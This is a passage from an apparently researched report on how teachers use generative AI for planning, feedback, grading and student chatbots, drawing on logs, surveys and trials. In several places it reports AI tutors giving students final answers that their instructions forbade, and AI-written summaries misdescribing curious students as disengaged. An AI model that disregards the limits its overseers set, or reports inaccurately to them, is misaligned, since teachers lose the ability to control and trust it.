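The AI often added things that the teacher hadn't mentioned. Teachers asked about matching their teaching to official learning standards in 34.2% of conversations, but the subject came up in 61.9% including the AI's replies. For critical thinking and inquiry, the share rose from 42.4% to 67.6%. Liu and colleagues regard these additions as useful teaching ideas that the teachers had not thought to request.

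In more than a quarter of conversations, the AI brought up standards when the teacher had not. This is a problem for anyone who relies on standards as a check. If a fractions plan includes a line naming the official standard it meets, it looks as if someone has already checked the plan, but the teacher would still have to look up the standard and compare the two. Rubrics raise the same problem. Teachers asked the AI to write a grading rubric in about one conversation in eight, and they sometimes then asked for feedback in the rubric's terms. A rubric written by the AI can be good, but it isn't an independent check on the AI's feedback unless the teacher has first decided that she agrees with it.

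The labels are too unreliable to show exactly how much the AI added. When two trained people labelled the AI's replies separately, their agreement was only 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Haiku's agreement with people was similar, at 0.34. Haiku also tended to assign broader labels than people did, which could make the AI's replies look richer than they were.

The researchers then had people review Haiku's labels instead of starting from scratch, and agreement with Haiku on the replies jumped to 0.87. Liu and colleagues suggest that the labels may have helped people notice reasonable readings they would otherwise have missed, or that people may have been too willing to accept the labels. A teacher who reviews an AI lesson plan instead of writing her own is in much the same position, and she may also agree with ideas she would not have come up with herself.

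### Steering a lesson plan

The first author reanalyzed the same conversations in a doctoral thesis, *AI-Powered K-12 Instruction* (Liu, 2026), which describes teachers who read a response and then make a further request. A middle-school teacher requested a 45-minute lesson on comparing primary and secondary historical sources, then asked for a simpler version for students reading two grades below their level. A biology teacher received a full lesson on human impact on ecosystems, then asked for just the opening scenario to put on a slide. In about 44% of conversations, teachers described their students, their classroom or what the students were preparing for.

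In most of the changes in Liu's examples, teachers wanted the material simpler, shorter, in another language or in a form they could print. Teachers know their classes and can see at a glance that a text is too hard, so they are best equipped for this kind of check. Fewer teachers questioned whether the AI was right. Liu describes a "small but meaningful subset" of requests in which teachers asked for sources or checked an answer.

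Some teachers accepted ideas they hadn't requested. One asked for a lesson plan on volume formulas, and the AI added a hands-on activity in which students fill boxes. In the next message, the teacher asked for a printable version. The log doesn't show how carefully the teacher had read the plan.

Teachers gave up the most control in grading. Some pasted in students' work and asked for an evaluation without supplying a rubric or any criteria, occasionally for several students in one conversation. This left the standard for good work up to the AI, and that standard could have changed from one student to the next. This is the opposite of the condition that the Punjab teachers set for AI marking. Liu writes only that "some educators" did this, so it may have been uncommon.

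These logs also record only the chat, so they don't show whether a teacher later rewrote much of the plan or never taught it.

### Suggested next steps

Liu also studied the suggestions Colleague AI made for teachers' next requests. After each reply, the service showed up to two short ones, such as making a worksheet or adding a quick check of students' understanding. If the teacher clicked one, it became their next message. Between September and December 2025, the service showed 567,577 suggestions to 8,153 teachers and other educators, who clicked 4.04% of them.

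The low figure could mean that teachers used their judgement to pick only what they needed, or that most of the suggestions were poor. Liu favours the first reading. About half of the educators clicked a suggestion at least once, and 64% of those who did came back and clicked another, which they probably wouldn't have done if the results had been useless. But the most active tenth of those who ever clicked accounted for just over half of all clicks.

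Teachers clicked 7.2% of suggestions on their first day with the feature and 2.7% after more than 60 days. Liu thinks they may have learned what to ask for and stopped needing prompts, although the novelty may also have worn off. Either way, they did not become more dependent on the suggestions with experience.

Liu looked at 20,472 cases in which the service showed a teacher two suggestions and the teacher clicked exactly one. Teachers chose the offer to generate a worksheet in 75% of the pairs that included it, and the offer to anticipate students' misconceptions in only 29% of the pairs that included that. Suggestions that promised to save effort also did much better than those that mentioned what other teachers do. Liu concludes that teachers prefer suggestions that produce something they can use immediately, and worries that this preference could favour efficiency over deeper thinking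 about teaching.

A teacher may turn down help with misconceptions because she doesn't need it. If she has taught fractions for ten years, she already knows that some children will turn the wrong fraction upside down, and she would rather have the worksheet. That would match the Punjab interviews, in which teachers handed over the production of material and kept decisions about what students needed. A first-year teacher would gain more from a list of likely mistakes, but she may turn it down because she has twenty minutes left and needs something to hand out. The two reasons can't be told apart from the log, which records the same click for both.

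Ignoring a suggestion is also weak evidence that a teacher is in charge. The two suggestions appear below a full reply from the AI, and a teacher can ignore both and use the reply unchanged.

### Comments that go out unchanged

Feedback on students' answers is easier to study because some software keeps both the AI's draft and the version the teacher sent. *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,349 such pairs from 117 teachers who used Tutoria, a feedback tool. The students, some of them in Brazilian high schools, were answering short questions in subjects such as chemistry and computer science. Some of the pairs came from ordinary classes and others from earlier controlled studies.

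The teachers sent 77.8% of the drafts unchanged. Nearly half of the teachers never edited a draft, while the tenth who edited most often changed about two-thirds or more of theirs. The average teacher saw only about a dozen drafts, and a few saw far more, so some of those who never edited may have seen little to object to. Similarly, in a British classroom trial reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), supervising tutors approved 74.4% of an AI tutor's 3,617 draft messages unchanged.

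In Tutoria, the teacher marks an answer as correct, partly correct or incorrect before the AI writes a comment. A teacher who accepts the comment has therefore judged the answer herself but let the AI decide how to explain the mistake. If a student writes 3/8 for 3/4 ÷ 1/2, the comment could give the answer, ask what dividing by a half means, or remind the student of the rule. These are different ways of teaching, and in most cases students received the one the AI chose.

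The teachers who edited drafts seem to have read them first. The drafts they changed averaged about 48 words, compared with 42 for the others, and they cut them to about 41. They often replaced an explanation with a brief correction, which Borchers and colleagues note moves feedback away from the most informative type. A student may be more likely to read the shorter comment, but will learn less from it about why the answer was wrong.

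University teachers also seem to let AI work more independently on assessment than on teaching. In 2025 Anthropic analysed about 74,000 conversations between educators and its Claude models. About 57% were about developing curricula and only 7% about assessing students. Campus Technology's *Top 3 Faculty Uses of Gen AI* (2025) reports that 77.4% of the use for teaching and classroom materials was "augmentation", in which the person and the AI work through the task together. For keeping student records and evaluating performance, 48.9% was "automation", in which the AI does the task largely by itself. These categories describe only the conversation, so a teacher who asked for a grade in one message and then spent ten minutes checking it would still count as automating.

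## When the AI speaks to students directly

AI comes closest to instructional authority when it talks to students directly. It chooses the next question, gives hints and explains mistakes, all of which Hunter counted among the teacher's own decisions during a lesson. A teacher can read an AI-written worksheet before her class does, but she can't read every chatbot reply to thirty students before they see it.

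### A pilot in Washington State

In spring 2025, 21 teachers from four public school districts and one independent school in Washington State tried new AI classroom tools with their classes for seven weeks. The tools came from Colleague AI, the company whose planning service Liu and colleagues studied. *AI as a Teaching Partner* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 600 students in grades 6 to 12 took part. The teachers were paid volunteers, and students could choose a version of each activity without AI.

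At the start, 95% of the teachers saw clear value in AI for preparing lessons, but 57% rated it only "somewhat" or "not at all" effective for live teaching. Liu and colleagues conclude that the teachers saw AI as a backstage tool, much as teachers elsewhere call it an assistant. But the 57% includes teachers who answered "somewhat" and so saw some use for AI in class. The question was also about effectiveness, and a teacher can doubt that a chatbot works in class without having a view on who should be in charge.

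The researchers had a stake in the product, so the failures they report are more convincing than the praise. Four of the nine authors list the company as their affiliation, and the other five list the University of Washington. Colleague AI's undated team page includes eight of the nine, three of them under a partnership with a university centre. It lists Min Sun as co-founder and Lief Esbenshade as head of product and research.

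### What the teacher controls

The pilot tested four tools, which left different things to the teacher.

| Tool | What it does | What the teacher controls |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching Aide | Discusses a set topic with each student | The AI's instructions and opening message; she can preview, watch and join conversations |
| AI Tutor | Answers whatever students ask | She can read the saved conversations and their summaries |
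| AI grading | Scores work and comments on it | The rubric, whether students see the comments at once, and the final grade |
| Student Growth Insights | Lists common questions and mistakes | What to do about them |

With the Teaching Aide, a teacher writes instructions that only the AI receives. For the fractions lesson, she might tell it to ask how many half-metre pieces fit in the ribbon, to wait for an attempt before giving a hint, and to stop once the student can explain the answer. During class, a dashboard shows who has started and who has finished, and students can call her into a conversation. Teachers in another study, *Will It Teach as Intended?* (2026), wanted similar features in student chatbots, including control over the topic and real-time monitoring, but they also worried about students' privacy.

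These controls let the teacher set the goal and the limits. Within those limits, the AI makes the moment-to-moment choices unless she steps in, and she can attend to only one conversation at a time.

The teacher can follow the others through summaries, but the AI writes those too. Teachers in the pilot checked more than 140 summaries and rated about two-thirds of them fully accurate. Of the responses about whole-class reports, 53% were "completely accurate" and 47% "partly accurate". Liu and colleagues combine the two and state that all respondents found the reports factually accurate. Some of the errors could mislead a teacher who doesn't know the student, such as a substitute. When curious students spent their conversations testing what the AI could do, it tended to report that they were less engaged and needed academic support, which their own teachers knew was wrong.

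Previewing a chatbot has limits too, because teachers tend to test it as a cooperative student would. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, studied 87 educators in higher education who built chatbots during an online course. The educators released 36 of the chatbots, which people used in 902 conversations. In their own tests, the educators had tried 91% of the ordinary uses that came up later, but only 6 of the 23 kinds of misuse that users attempted with particular chatbots, such as demanding answers or asking for a finished essay. In 92% of the cases where a chatbot wrongly gave answers, its instructions had told it not to. The users were adults, and schoolchildren may behave differently, but a written rule does not guarantee that a chatbot will follow it.

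### What happened in the conversations

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher-Authored Prompts for Configuring Student-AI Dialogue*, analysed logs from the same pilot of 1,479 Teaching Aide conversations, set up by 16 teachers, between the AI and 878 students. The earlier report gives 18 teachers and up to 600 students for this tool, so the totals are uncertain. An AI model labelled the conversations, and in a sample of 50, its labels matched a human reader's for 87% of the most important labels.

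About 71% of students' conversations with the AI stayed fully on the task the teacher had set, another 28% stayed partly on it, and fewer than 1% left it altogether.

Students' thinking was often shallower than the teacher wanted. The researchers rated it on the four-level Depth of Knowledge scale, which runs from recalling facts (level 1), through applying and explaining ideas (level 2), to reasoning with evidence (level 3) and extended investigation (level 4). In 38% of the conversations they could compare, the student stayed below the level the teacher had aimed for. This rose to 46% when the teacher aimed for level 3. In the fractions lesson, a student could stay on task for ten minutes, chatting about ribbons and getting 3/2 by applying the rule, but never say why the rule works, which was the point of the lesson.

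Teachers' instructions seemed to make some difference. Conversations came about a fifth of a level closer to the target when the teacher had told the AI what counted as finished, such as two discussion points backed by evidence. The service had a built-in instruction that discouraged giving final answers, but the AI still gave them in 16.2% of conversations where the teacher had not repeated the rule, compared with 7.7% where the teacher had. Students who asked outright for the answer were also about twice as likely to get it (26.1% against 12.5%). Liu and colleagues think most of these answers came after long attempts to help, when a human tutor might also have given the answer.

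Most teachers let the software decide much of how to help students. Of their 94 sets of instructions for it, about a fifth ruled out direct answers, and about 5% required students to try the problem before getting help. The instructions were not randomly assigned, so teachers who wrote stricter ones may also have set different tasks or supervised more closely.

### Which activities worked

Teachers reported better results when the conversation led to something students needed, such as notes for a seminar, an essay plan or a hypothesis for a lab. A language teacher said that multilingual students who had been reluctant to speak in class practised with the AI first and then joined in more. Repeated use also went better than a single trial, although teachers whose first attempt went badly may have stopped using it.

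The most common complaint was that the AI wrote too much. Younger students struggled with long replies containing several questions, and some responded only when a teacher told them to pick one question and start there. In maths, the AI handled diagrams, geometric figures and tables badly, and students were annoyed that it would not give them the answer when ChatGPT would. The tool was supposed to help students without the teacher's constant attention, but it worked best when the teacher was walking around the room. Where the teacher was less involved, students were more likely to treat the AI as entertainment or give up.

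Overall, 28% of teachers said that most of their students took part thoughtfully, and 66% described mixed engagement. About a third said the AI had meaningfully helped students learn, but the pilot did not test what students had learned. In *From Co-Design to Metacognitive Laziness*, Yunus, Gay and Lee (2025) looked at exam results in Singapore after vocational lecturers helped design a revision chatbot. The lecturers reported fewer repeated questions and more confident students, but overall results did not improve significantly.

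### Comments and scores

Nineteen of the Washington teachers also tried AI grading. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that students in 33 classrooms handed in 936 pieces of work. In the typical classroom, the AI scored 92% of the work. All seven authors also worked on the main pilot report.

Teachers preferred the AI's written comments to its scores. A marine biology teacher found the comments "fairly accurate", but the AI scored some students out of 20 and others out of 10 on an assignment worth 10 points. An engineering teacher said the AI took off points for things that weren't in the rubric. A teacher can keep the useful parts of a comment and delete the rest, but she can't do that with a score.

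Not everyone liked the preferred comments. Of the 13 teachers who answered a survey, 57% found them clear and useful to themselves, their students or both. Another 24% called them vague or unhelpful, and 18% (about two teachers) called them incorrect or misleading.

The teachers said they did not treat the AI's output as final. One engineering teacher compared the tool to a teaching assistant that gives quick first comments, but still made the final grading decisions. An English teacher asked the AI to rewrite its feedback as one paragraph "in teacher voice", which changed the tone of the feedback but not necessarily its assessment of the work.

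This evidence comes from surveys and interviews. The published logs show how much work the AI scored, but not how often teachers changed a score. In the Tutoria study, teachers sent most AI comments to students unchanged, so the Washington teachers may have been less careful than they said. Experiments that plant wrong marks test this more directly. The AI also influenced the marking standard, since more than 60% of the surveyed teachers used rubrics it had written. Most of them made minor changes to the rubrics, and none made major ones.

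Teachers could let students see the AI's comments immediately and submit a second draft. This was one of the tool's main attractions, since an English teacher who normally took two or three weeks to grade writing could offer comments at once. But a misleading comment could also reach the student before the teacher had read it. On average, only 8.7% of students submitted work more than once.

A science teacher asked students whether AI could grade all their work, and they all said no. They wanted the teacher to see their "jokes and emotions", though they liked the idea of using AI to check a draft before handing it in. The teacher thought the AI's feedback was better than their own.

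### When the system and the teacher disagree

Once students have seen an AI's judgement, the teacher may have to explain it even if she can change it. In the Washington pilot, grade 11 students asked their teacher why they had received such positive comments but such a low score, and whether the grade was right.

Yin, Karumbaiah and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Breaks, Teachers Repair*, call dealing with such problems "pedagogical repair". Between July and November 2025, they held eight focus groups with 26 schoolteachers in the US Midwest. The teachers discussed tutoring and grading software, and systems that monitor attention or predict which students are at risk, many of which need not involve generative AI. They described cases where these systems had failed or might fail, and how they would respond.

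The teachers who had used automated grading said it sometimes contradicted what they had taught. It penalised creative answers and marked synonyms wrong, and one teacher said students came to them confused because the computer had told them something else. The teacher then had to work out what the student had been told, explain which parts to ignore and repeat what mattered. Another teacher, who found that the software had added to the work, said, "I'm correcting the AI's feedback too."

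The teacher still makes the final decision in these cases, but only for students who ask. A student who rewrites an essay because the AI recommended a different structure has followed the AI's judgement, and the teacher may never find out that they disagreed with the recommendation. By the definition used here, the AI has instructional authority in such a case, even if the teacher decides every grade.

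Measures of engagement cause a different kind of disagreement because they replace a judgment teachers normally make by watching students. One teacher said a system can mark quiet students as disengaged when they are listening and thinking. Another said eye contact is disrespectful in some cultures, so software that counts it as attention will misjudge some students. One teacher also said students learn "what makes the dashboard happy" rather than what helps them understand.

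The teacher's managers can also see some of these measures. One teacher described a principal becoming concerned about classroom management because a system flagged more students in that teacher's classes than in anyone else's. The teacher's wording doesn't make clear whether this had happened or was a prediction. Either way, the teacher would have to defend their own view of the class against the software's flags. Other teachers expected to be pressured to use whatever the district had bought, and to be judged partly on whether they used it.

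The fixes in these cases are mostly decisions about when to look at the software and how much to believe it. Some teachers planned to get to know new students before reading any risk scores, and to tell colleagues when they thought a label was wrong. After an alert about a student's behaviour, they would look more closely and rely on what they saw themselves. Most of the Punjab teachers likewise kept emotional support as their own job.

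The focus groups can't show how common such problems are. Yin and colleagues asked teachers to describe breakdowns, so the teachers had little reason to mention software that worked, and much of what they described was problems they expected. Their accounts of grading and tutoring software, which some had used, are stronger evidence than their fears about monitoring.

Teachers may also overestimate how readily students will side with the AI. In *Mind the Trust Gap* (2026), many teachers worried that students would trust an AI system more than their teachers, while students said they would trust human teachers more. One teacher with 15 years' experience thought students might prefer to have an AI choose their groups because they suspect teachers of simply separating troublemakers. The Washington students' refusal of AI grading is consistent with what students said in the study. But students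 who trust their teacher more in general can still act on the AI's comment because it arrives first.

### Whether classroom use changed teachers' minds

The Washington pilot can't show whether using AI with students changes what teachers think it is for, because its two surveys covered different things. At the start, 21 teachers rated AI tools in general. At the end, 14 rated Colleague AI in particular, and the seven who did not answer may have been less enthusiastic. The 14 who did gave it high marks for feedback and for showing what students understood, and rated their likelihood of recommending it at 8 out of 10 on average.

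Teachers became more comfortable with the Teaching Aide. Two of the 18 who used it lacked confidence after their first session, but none did by their last, when 44% were "very confident" about using it again and 56% "somewhat confident". This confidence is separate from their views about who makes the teaching decisions, because a teacher can become very good at running AI discussions and still see them as one more exercise, like a worksheet.

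Teachers seem to have continued to describe the AI as an assistant. Liu and colleagues say that teachers consistently called the tool a teaching assistant or learning partner, not a replacement for the teacher, so the researchers renamed it from "AI Discussion" to "Teaching Aide". One teacher, who like the AI preferred asking questions to giving answers, went a little further and said the two would "get along as teachers". The researchers call AI a "third agent" in the classroom alongside the teacher and students, which suggests a larger role than most of the teachers gave it.

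Some evidence from a workshop suggests that hands-on experience can change teachers' views of AI. In *A Guiding Framework for K-12 Teachers in Creating AI-powered Learning Technologies* (2026), teachers learned to build classroom software by describing what they wanted to an AI. They arrived thinking of AI as a possible substitute for teachers and moved towards seeing it as a collaborator. One said, "I realized AI isn't replacing what I do as a teacher". But they were designing the tools, which may be the most reassuring way to encounter them, and the workshop did not have them teach a class that was using AI.

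Use after the pilot suggests that teachers' interest in using AI in the classroom remained limited. *Generative AI in K-12 Classrooms* (Esbenshade, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tracked 2,891 teachers who used Colleague AI in 12 Washington districts between September and December 2025. Planning features, including the general chat assistant, made up 60% to 99% of use, depending on the district, and frequent users concentrated on them more than occasional users did. Most of these teachers had not been in the pilot, and few would have had its weekly meetings and help with writing instructions for the AI.

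## How the perceived role affects adoption

Most teachers in the United States and Britain now use generative AI for their work, but the role they give it may not explain why. A teacher who thinks of AI as an assistant may feel comfortable enough to try it, as one of the teachers Huang interviewed did. Another teacher with the same view may decide that an assistant whose work she has to check isn't worth the trouble.

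### How many teachers use AI

Brenan reports that 59% of US school educators used AI tools in the 2025–26 school year. RAND, a research organisation, found that 53% of US maths, science and English teachers used AI for planning or teaching in spring 2025, up more than 25 percentage points in a year, according to Route Fifty's *State leaders can shape responsible AI use in schools, report finds* (2025). The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights non-profit, found that 85% of US teachers used AI in the 2024–25 school year, as reported in GovTech's *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (2026). The surveys cover different teachers and define use differently, so a teacher who once asked ChatGPT to shorten an email might count as a user in one survey and not in another.

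Growth in US teachers' use of AI seems to have stopped for now. *More Teachers Are Using AI in Their Classrooms. Here's Why* (Langreo, 2026) gives Education Week survey figures for the share of teachers who use AI even "a little", which was 34% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 61% in 2025. By November 2026, Langreo was reporting a plateau. Gallup's figures look flat too. *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* (Malek Ash and Senseman), which describes a Gallup survey from early 2026, cites earlier research that had already put use at six in ten.

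Teachers' use of AI in Britain was still rising in 2026. The National Education Union surveyed 9,408 of its members in English state schools, and 76% said they used AI for day-to-day work, up from 53% a year before (National Education Union's *State of education*). YouGov surveyed 1,033 UK teachers in June 2026 for Bett, an education technology show. Kenney reports that eight in ten used AI for work and four in ten used it every week (*AI use 'cuts teacher workload but not hours worked', study suggests*). Bett Brasil, the show's Brazilian branch, puts weekly use higher, at 52%, but both report that it had doubled in a year.

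In 2026, 47% of the same UK teachers thought they would use AI more in the coming year, down from 68% in 2025. Bett's portfolio director took this as a sign that enthusiasm was cooling. It could also mean that many teachers now use AI as often as they need to.

Figures like these count people who use AI, so they are a poor measure of how much of their work they use it for. Wespieser, in *From novelty to normal*, describes a more precise question from Teacher Tapp, an app that asks teachers in England three questions a day. In late 2025, 54% of the teachers who had used AI said they used it for lesson planning. But when Teacher Tapp asked teachers about their most recent lesson, only 14% had used AI to plan it, 13% for part of the plan and 1% for all of it. The question about one lesson is probably the better guide to what teachers do, because they don't have to sum up their own habits.

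Software records also show occasional use. SchoolAI sells lesson generators, marking aids and student chatbots, and a GovTech article reports that about a third of the teachers studied used the platform in any given week. Only 1% logged in on 50 or more days. These records cover a single product, so they can't distinguish a teacher who switched to ChatGPT from one who stopped using AI.

### What they use it for

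Two British surveys asked teachers who use AI which tasks they use it for.

| Task | Teacher Tapp, England, late 2025 | YouGov, UK, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lesson planning | 54% | 76% (includes worksheets and other resources) |
| Quizzes | 50% | not listed |
| Test materials | 45% | not listed |
| Letters to parents | 41% | 39% |
| School reports | 39% | 39% |
| Marking | 46% | 8% |
| Teaching the lesson | 11% | not listed |

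The surveys' figures are close for letters and reports but not for marking. Teacher Tapp may have counted anyone who had ever tried AI for marking, or its question may have covered feedback as well as grades. Wespieser describes use for marking as "more limited in depth" and concludes that most use is for other tasks, so the 46% is best read as an upper limit.

In the union's survey, 61% of all respondents use AI to make resources and 41% use it to plan lessons. This matches the teachers in Punjab, who accepted AI drafts of plans and tests but set the learning objectives themselves.

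*Teaching With AI* (American Institutes for Research, 2026) reports that 94% of educators in one American district used AI in some capacity and 56% used it regularly. They used it more for planning and messages to parents than for grading or feedback. The researchers listed "AI as an assistant" among the opportunities they heard about. They didn't compare teachers who saw AI this way with teachers who didn't, so the study can't show whether this view encouraged use.

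### The Technology Acceptance Model

Researchers who study why people adopt new software usually start from the Technology Acceptance Model, which the information systems researcher Fred Davis proposed in 1989. Its two main factors are perceived usefulness, the degree to which a person believes a technology would improve their performance, and perceived ease of use, the degree to which they expect using it to be free of effort.

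In the model, people find a technology more useful if they find it easy to use. Both beliefs shape their attitude to it. Attitude and perceived usefulness then shape their intention to use it, which leads to actual use. Suppose a teacher asks ChatGPT for eight problems on dividing by a fraction. If she gets a usable set on the first try, she will probably think it helps her prepare lessons and plan to use it again. If she needs six attempts, the same problems will seem less helpful.

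The reasons that non-users gave Teacher Tapp only partly fit this model. Among the teachers who had never used AI for schoolwork (12% of the total), 56% were concerned about unreliable information and 35% thought AI would not save time because they would have to check the output, which are both doubts about usefulness. Only 19% said they lacked the confidence to learn how to use it, so difficulty seems to be a minor obstacle. But 46% mentioned cheating and plagiarism, and 46% worried that pupils would depend on AI too much. A teacher could find AI both useful and easy to use and still avoid it for these reasons.

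The basic model also does not include the role a teacher gives AI. She might judge it useful as a source of worksheets, as a second opinion on her lesson plan or as a replacement for planning altogether, and all three would raise the same usefulness score.

### Autonomy and risk

Dai, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI as a frenemy in teaching*, extended the model to include artificial autonomy, a concept close to perceived role. They asked teachers how far AI could carry out teaching tasks with little human involvement. They also measured risk aversion, a general preference for certainty even when a riskier choice might turn out as well or better.

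The 287 participants lived in 27 countries and regions, and most held university posts. Between September 2023 and May 2024, they answered through Prolific, a website that pays people to fill in questionnaires. All of them had tried generative AI, and 225 had used AI for teaching. Each looked at a picture of six levels of automation and chose the level that best matched AI's autonomy in education.

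Most teachers picked a level near the bottom of the scale. Twelve chose the lowest level, at which teachers work without AI, 130 chose the second, at which AI assists the teacher, and 94 chose the third, partial automation. In the upper half of the scale, 40 chose the fourth level, ten chose the fifth, and one thought AI could run teaching by itself.

Their written answers were similar. They called ChatGPT "auxiliary", an "assistant", a "supplement" and a "companion", and one said that its adoption should be decided "on a case-by-case basis".

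Dai and colleagues found that teachers who rated AI as more autonomous intended to use it slightly more. This is the opposite of what might be expected if the idea of an assistant made teachers more willing to use AI. Perceived usefulness accounted for almost all of the relationship between autonomy and intention.

The researchers measured each link in standard deviations so that different scales could be compared. Teachers who scored one standard deviation higher on autonomy scored about 0.19 higher on usefulness, and teachers who scored one higher on usefulness scored about 0.83 higher on intention. Multiplying the two gives an indirect link of about 0.16 between autonomy and intention. The direct link, with usefulness held constant, was 0.03, which was not distinguishable from zero.

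This finding may mean that teachers adopt AI because they expect it to help, rather than because of the role they give it, and that a tool that can do more on its own looks more helpful to them. But the finding is weaker than it appears from the statistics.

The researchers asked what AI can do rather than what it is for. A teacher may believe that AI could run her whole fractions lesson and still want it only for worksheets. They also fitted a straight line, so they could not detect whether enthusiasm peaks in the middle of the scale and falls at the top. Only 11 people chose the top two levels, and most of the comparison is between teachers who saw AI as assisting them and teachers who saw it as automating part of the job.

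The very strong link between usefulness and intention comes partly from the questionnaire. Teachers' answers on the two scales correlated at 0.88, and the researchers had to drop the attitude questions because the answers were almost indistinguishable from those on the other two scales. The final model explained 80% of the variation in intention, but teachers who say that AI improves their teaching and that they plan to use it may be expressing the same general opinion twice.

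The direction of causation is also unclear. A teacher who uses ChatGPT every week and likes it may come to rate its usefulness and autonomy more highly. The survey measured intentions at a single point in time, so it can't show which opinion came first or whether anyone acted on their intentions. The participants were also judging the ChatGPT of 2023 and 2024, which was far less capable than the models teachers use now.

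Risk-averse teachers intended to use AI less (a link of about −0.16), but they did not find it significantly less useful. This may be because most of the risks that teachers described in their written answers, such as shortcuts and cheating, came from students' use of ChatGPT, and few came from their own. A cautious lecturer could think that AI writes good quizzes and still hesitate to bring it into her course. The non-users in England had similar worries about pupils.

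Ease of use had no direct link to intention across the whole group, but it had a small one (about 0.14) among the 225 people who had already used AI for teaching. Dai and colleagues suggest that people who haven't tried it assume it will be easy, and learn how much effort it takes only when they start. Teachers' trust in AI may also help predict use, but the study's model did not include it.

### The Aila trial

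A survey can't show what happens when teachers get a tool designed for them. The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), an English charity that funds trials in schools, paid for a randomised test of Aila, an AI lesson planner. Oak National Academy, a publicly funded producer of curriculum materials, launched Aila in September 2024. Teachers can use it to create lesson plans and resources and adapt them for their pupils, such as by simplifying the text or using local examples, according to EEF's *New trial will find out if Oak's AI-powered lesson planning tool can reduce workload while maintaining quality*.

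EEF's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend* reports on a ten-week trial in 86 schools in autumn 2025, with teachers of Years 3 to 6 (pupils aged 7 to 11). The National Foundation for Educational Research (NFER) randomly assigned teachers to use Aila or avoid it. Both groups could use other AI tools, but neither was supposed to look for new resources on Oak's website. The teachers kept weekly diaries of their preparation time, and independent teachers judged the quality of the resources.

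Teachers in the Aila group spent about 2.5 hours a week preparing lessons and resources, compared with about 3.3 hours for the others, a difference of roughly 49 minutes, or 24%. Independent judges found the Aila group's resources no worse. The EEF gave the time result a high security rating, its measure of how reliable a finding is.

Teachers were assigned to the groups at random, so the difference is an effect of being assigned to use Aila, not of keener or quicker teachers choosing it. But the teachers knew which group they were in and recorded their own time, so some of the difference could come from how they filled in the diaries. The EEF also reports that teachers who used Aila more saved more time, but this is only a correlation, since nobody assigned teachers to use it more or less.

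Although Aila saved teachers time, they didn't use it much. In the Aila group, 81% tried it at least once, but in an average week they used it for about 7% of their lessons, and use fell over the ten weeks. Fewer than one in five felt it had meaningfully changed their planning or teaching, and many preferred other AI tools.

The low use of Aila is hard to reconcile with the large time saving. If a primary teacher gives 25 lessons a week, 7% is fewer than two lessons, and Aila would have had to save nearly half an hour on each. Yet the comparison group spent only about eight minutes per lesson on average. Both figures could still be right if teachers used Aila for the few lessons they would otherwise have written from scratch, which take far longer than average. Some of the saving may have had nothing to do with Aila, for instance because teachers in the Aila group also used other AI tools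 more.

### Planning from scratch

The EEF suggests that Aila's purpose may not have matched teachers' needs. Aila is mainly for planning whole lessons from scratch, which teachers didn't often need to do. Most already had plans and resources, and they still had to adapt whatever they downloaded from Aila.

A teacher who taught dividing by fractions last year already has a plan, slides and some idea of what went wrong. This year she may want only three easier problems or a clearer picture. A tool that writes complete lessons gives her a second plan to compare with the first, and more to adapt than if she had kept her own. A general chatbot suits her better because she can ask it for just the problems or the picture.

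Teachers seem to prefer general tools. Wespieser reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot dominate even among frequent users in England. Leiva, Ribeiro and colleagues found in *Analyzing Human-AI Interactions* that US teachers on a platform with specialised assistants relied overwhelmingly on its multi-purpose chatbot. This may be partly because general tools are free, familiar or already on school computers. On Colleague AI, teachers asked for help with an activity much more often than for a complete lesson plan.

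The rules for joining the trial make the low use more surprising. According to guidance from NFER (2025), teachers could take part only if they planned to make at least some resources from scratch. This excluded teachers who intended to rely entirely on ready-made materials and so had the least reason to use Aila. But the trial also excluded teachers who already used Aila at least once every half term, who were probably the most enthusiastic.

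New teachers have fewer old plans to adapt, and the benefits were greatest for teachers who were newer to the profession or less confident in their subject or teaching knowledge. Teachers also found Aila particularly useful for unfamiliar topics. In these situations, AI comes closest to being a source of knowledge, and teachers may be least able to check it.

New teachers may be less likely to use generative AI if they already have materials from someone else. *The Perceptions of GenAI Tools in Lesson Planning* (Smith-Mutegi, Miles and Mohorn-Mintah, 2026) studied nine early-career science and maths teachers on a university course in autumn 2023. Their instructor, who was also the lead researcher, demonstrated several AI tools. Some participants still held back, partly because of concerns about accuracy and ethics and partly because they relied on materials from their district or mentor.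 A study of nine people on one course can't show how common this is, but their reports are more believable because students had little to gain by telling their instructor that they had not used the tools.

The teachers' behaviour in the trial is indirect evidence of how they saw AI's role. Oak offered them a tool, Aila, that could write the lesson, but most went on planning as before and used it only occasionally. They may have refused to give AI the larger role, or they may just have had a usable lesson already.

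### The ChatGPT trial and the size of the saving

An earlier EEF trial tested ChatGPT on its own. EEF's *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* reports that 68 schools took part, with a written guide to help science teachers use the chatbot. NFER's evaluation summary, *ChatGPT for lesson planning and preparation*, covers 259 teachers of Years 7 and 8 (pupils aged 11 to 13). Those assigned to ChatGPT spent 56.2 minutes a week on preparation, 31% less than the 81.5 minutes spent by those without generative AI. There was no evidence of a difference in the quality of the resources. The teachers used ChatGPT selectively, for tasks such as generating questions and quizzes.

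The savings of 31% with ChatGPT and 24% with Aila do not show that ChatGPT saves more time. The comparison group in the ChatGPT trial used no generative AI, while the one in the Aila trial could use any tool except Aila, so the 24% is what Aila added to whatever teachers already had. The ChatGPT trial also covered only one subject, so teachers saved less time despite the larger percentage, about 25 minutes a week.

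Both savings are much smaller than teachers' own estimates. When Oak launched Aila, its research with around 60 teachers put the saving at about three and a half hours a week, according to Booth's *Meet Aila, Oak Academy's new AI assistant*. That is more than the 3.3 hours the comparison group in the later trial spent on all their preparation. In a 2025 Gallup survey of 2,232 US public-school teachers, those who used AI weekly estimated that it saved them 5.9 hours a week. Walton Family Foundation and Gallup's *Teaching for Tomorrow* calls this an "AI dividend" for teachers who take time to learn the tools.

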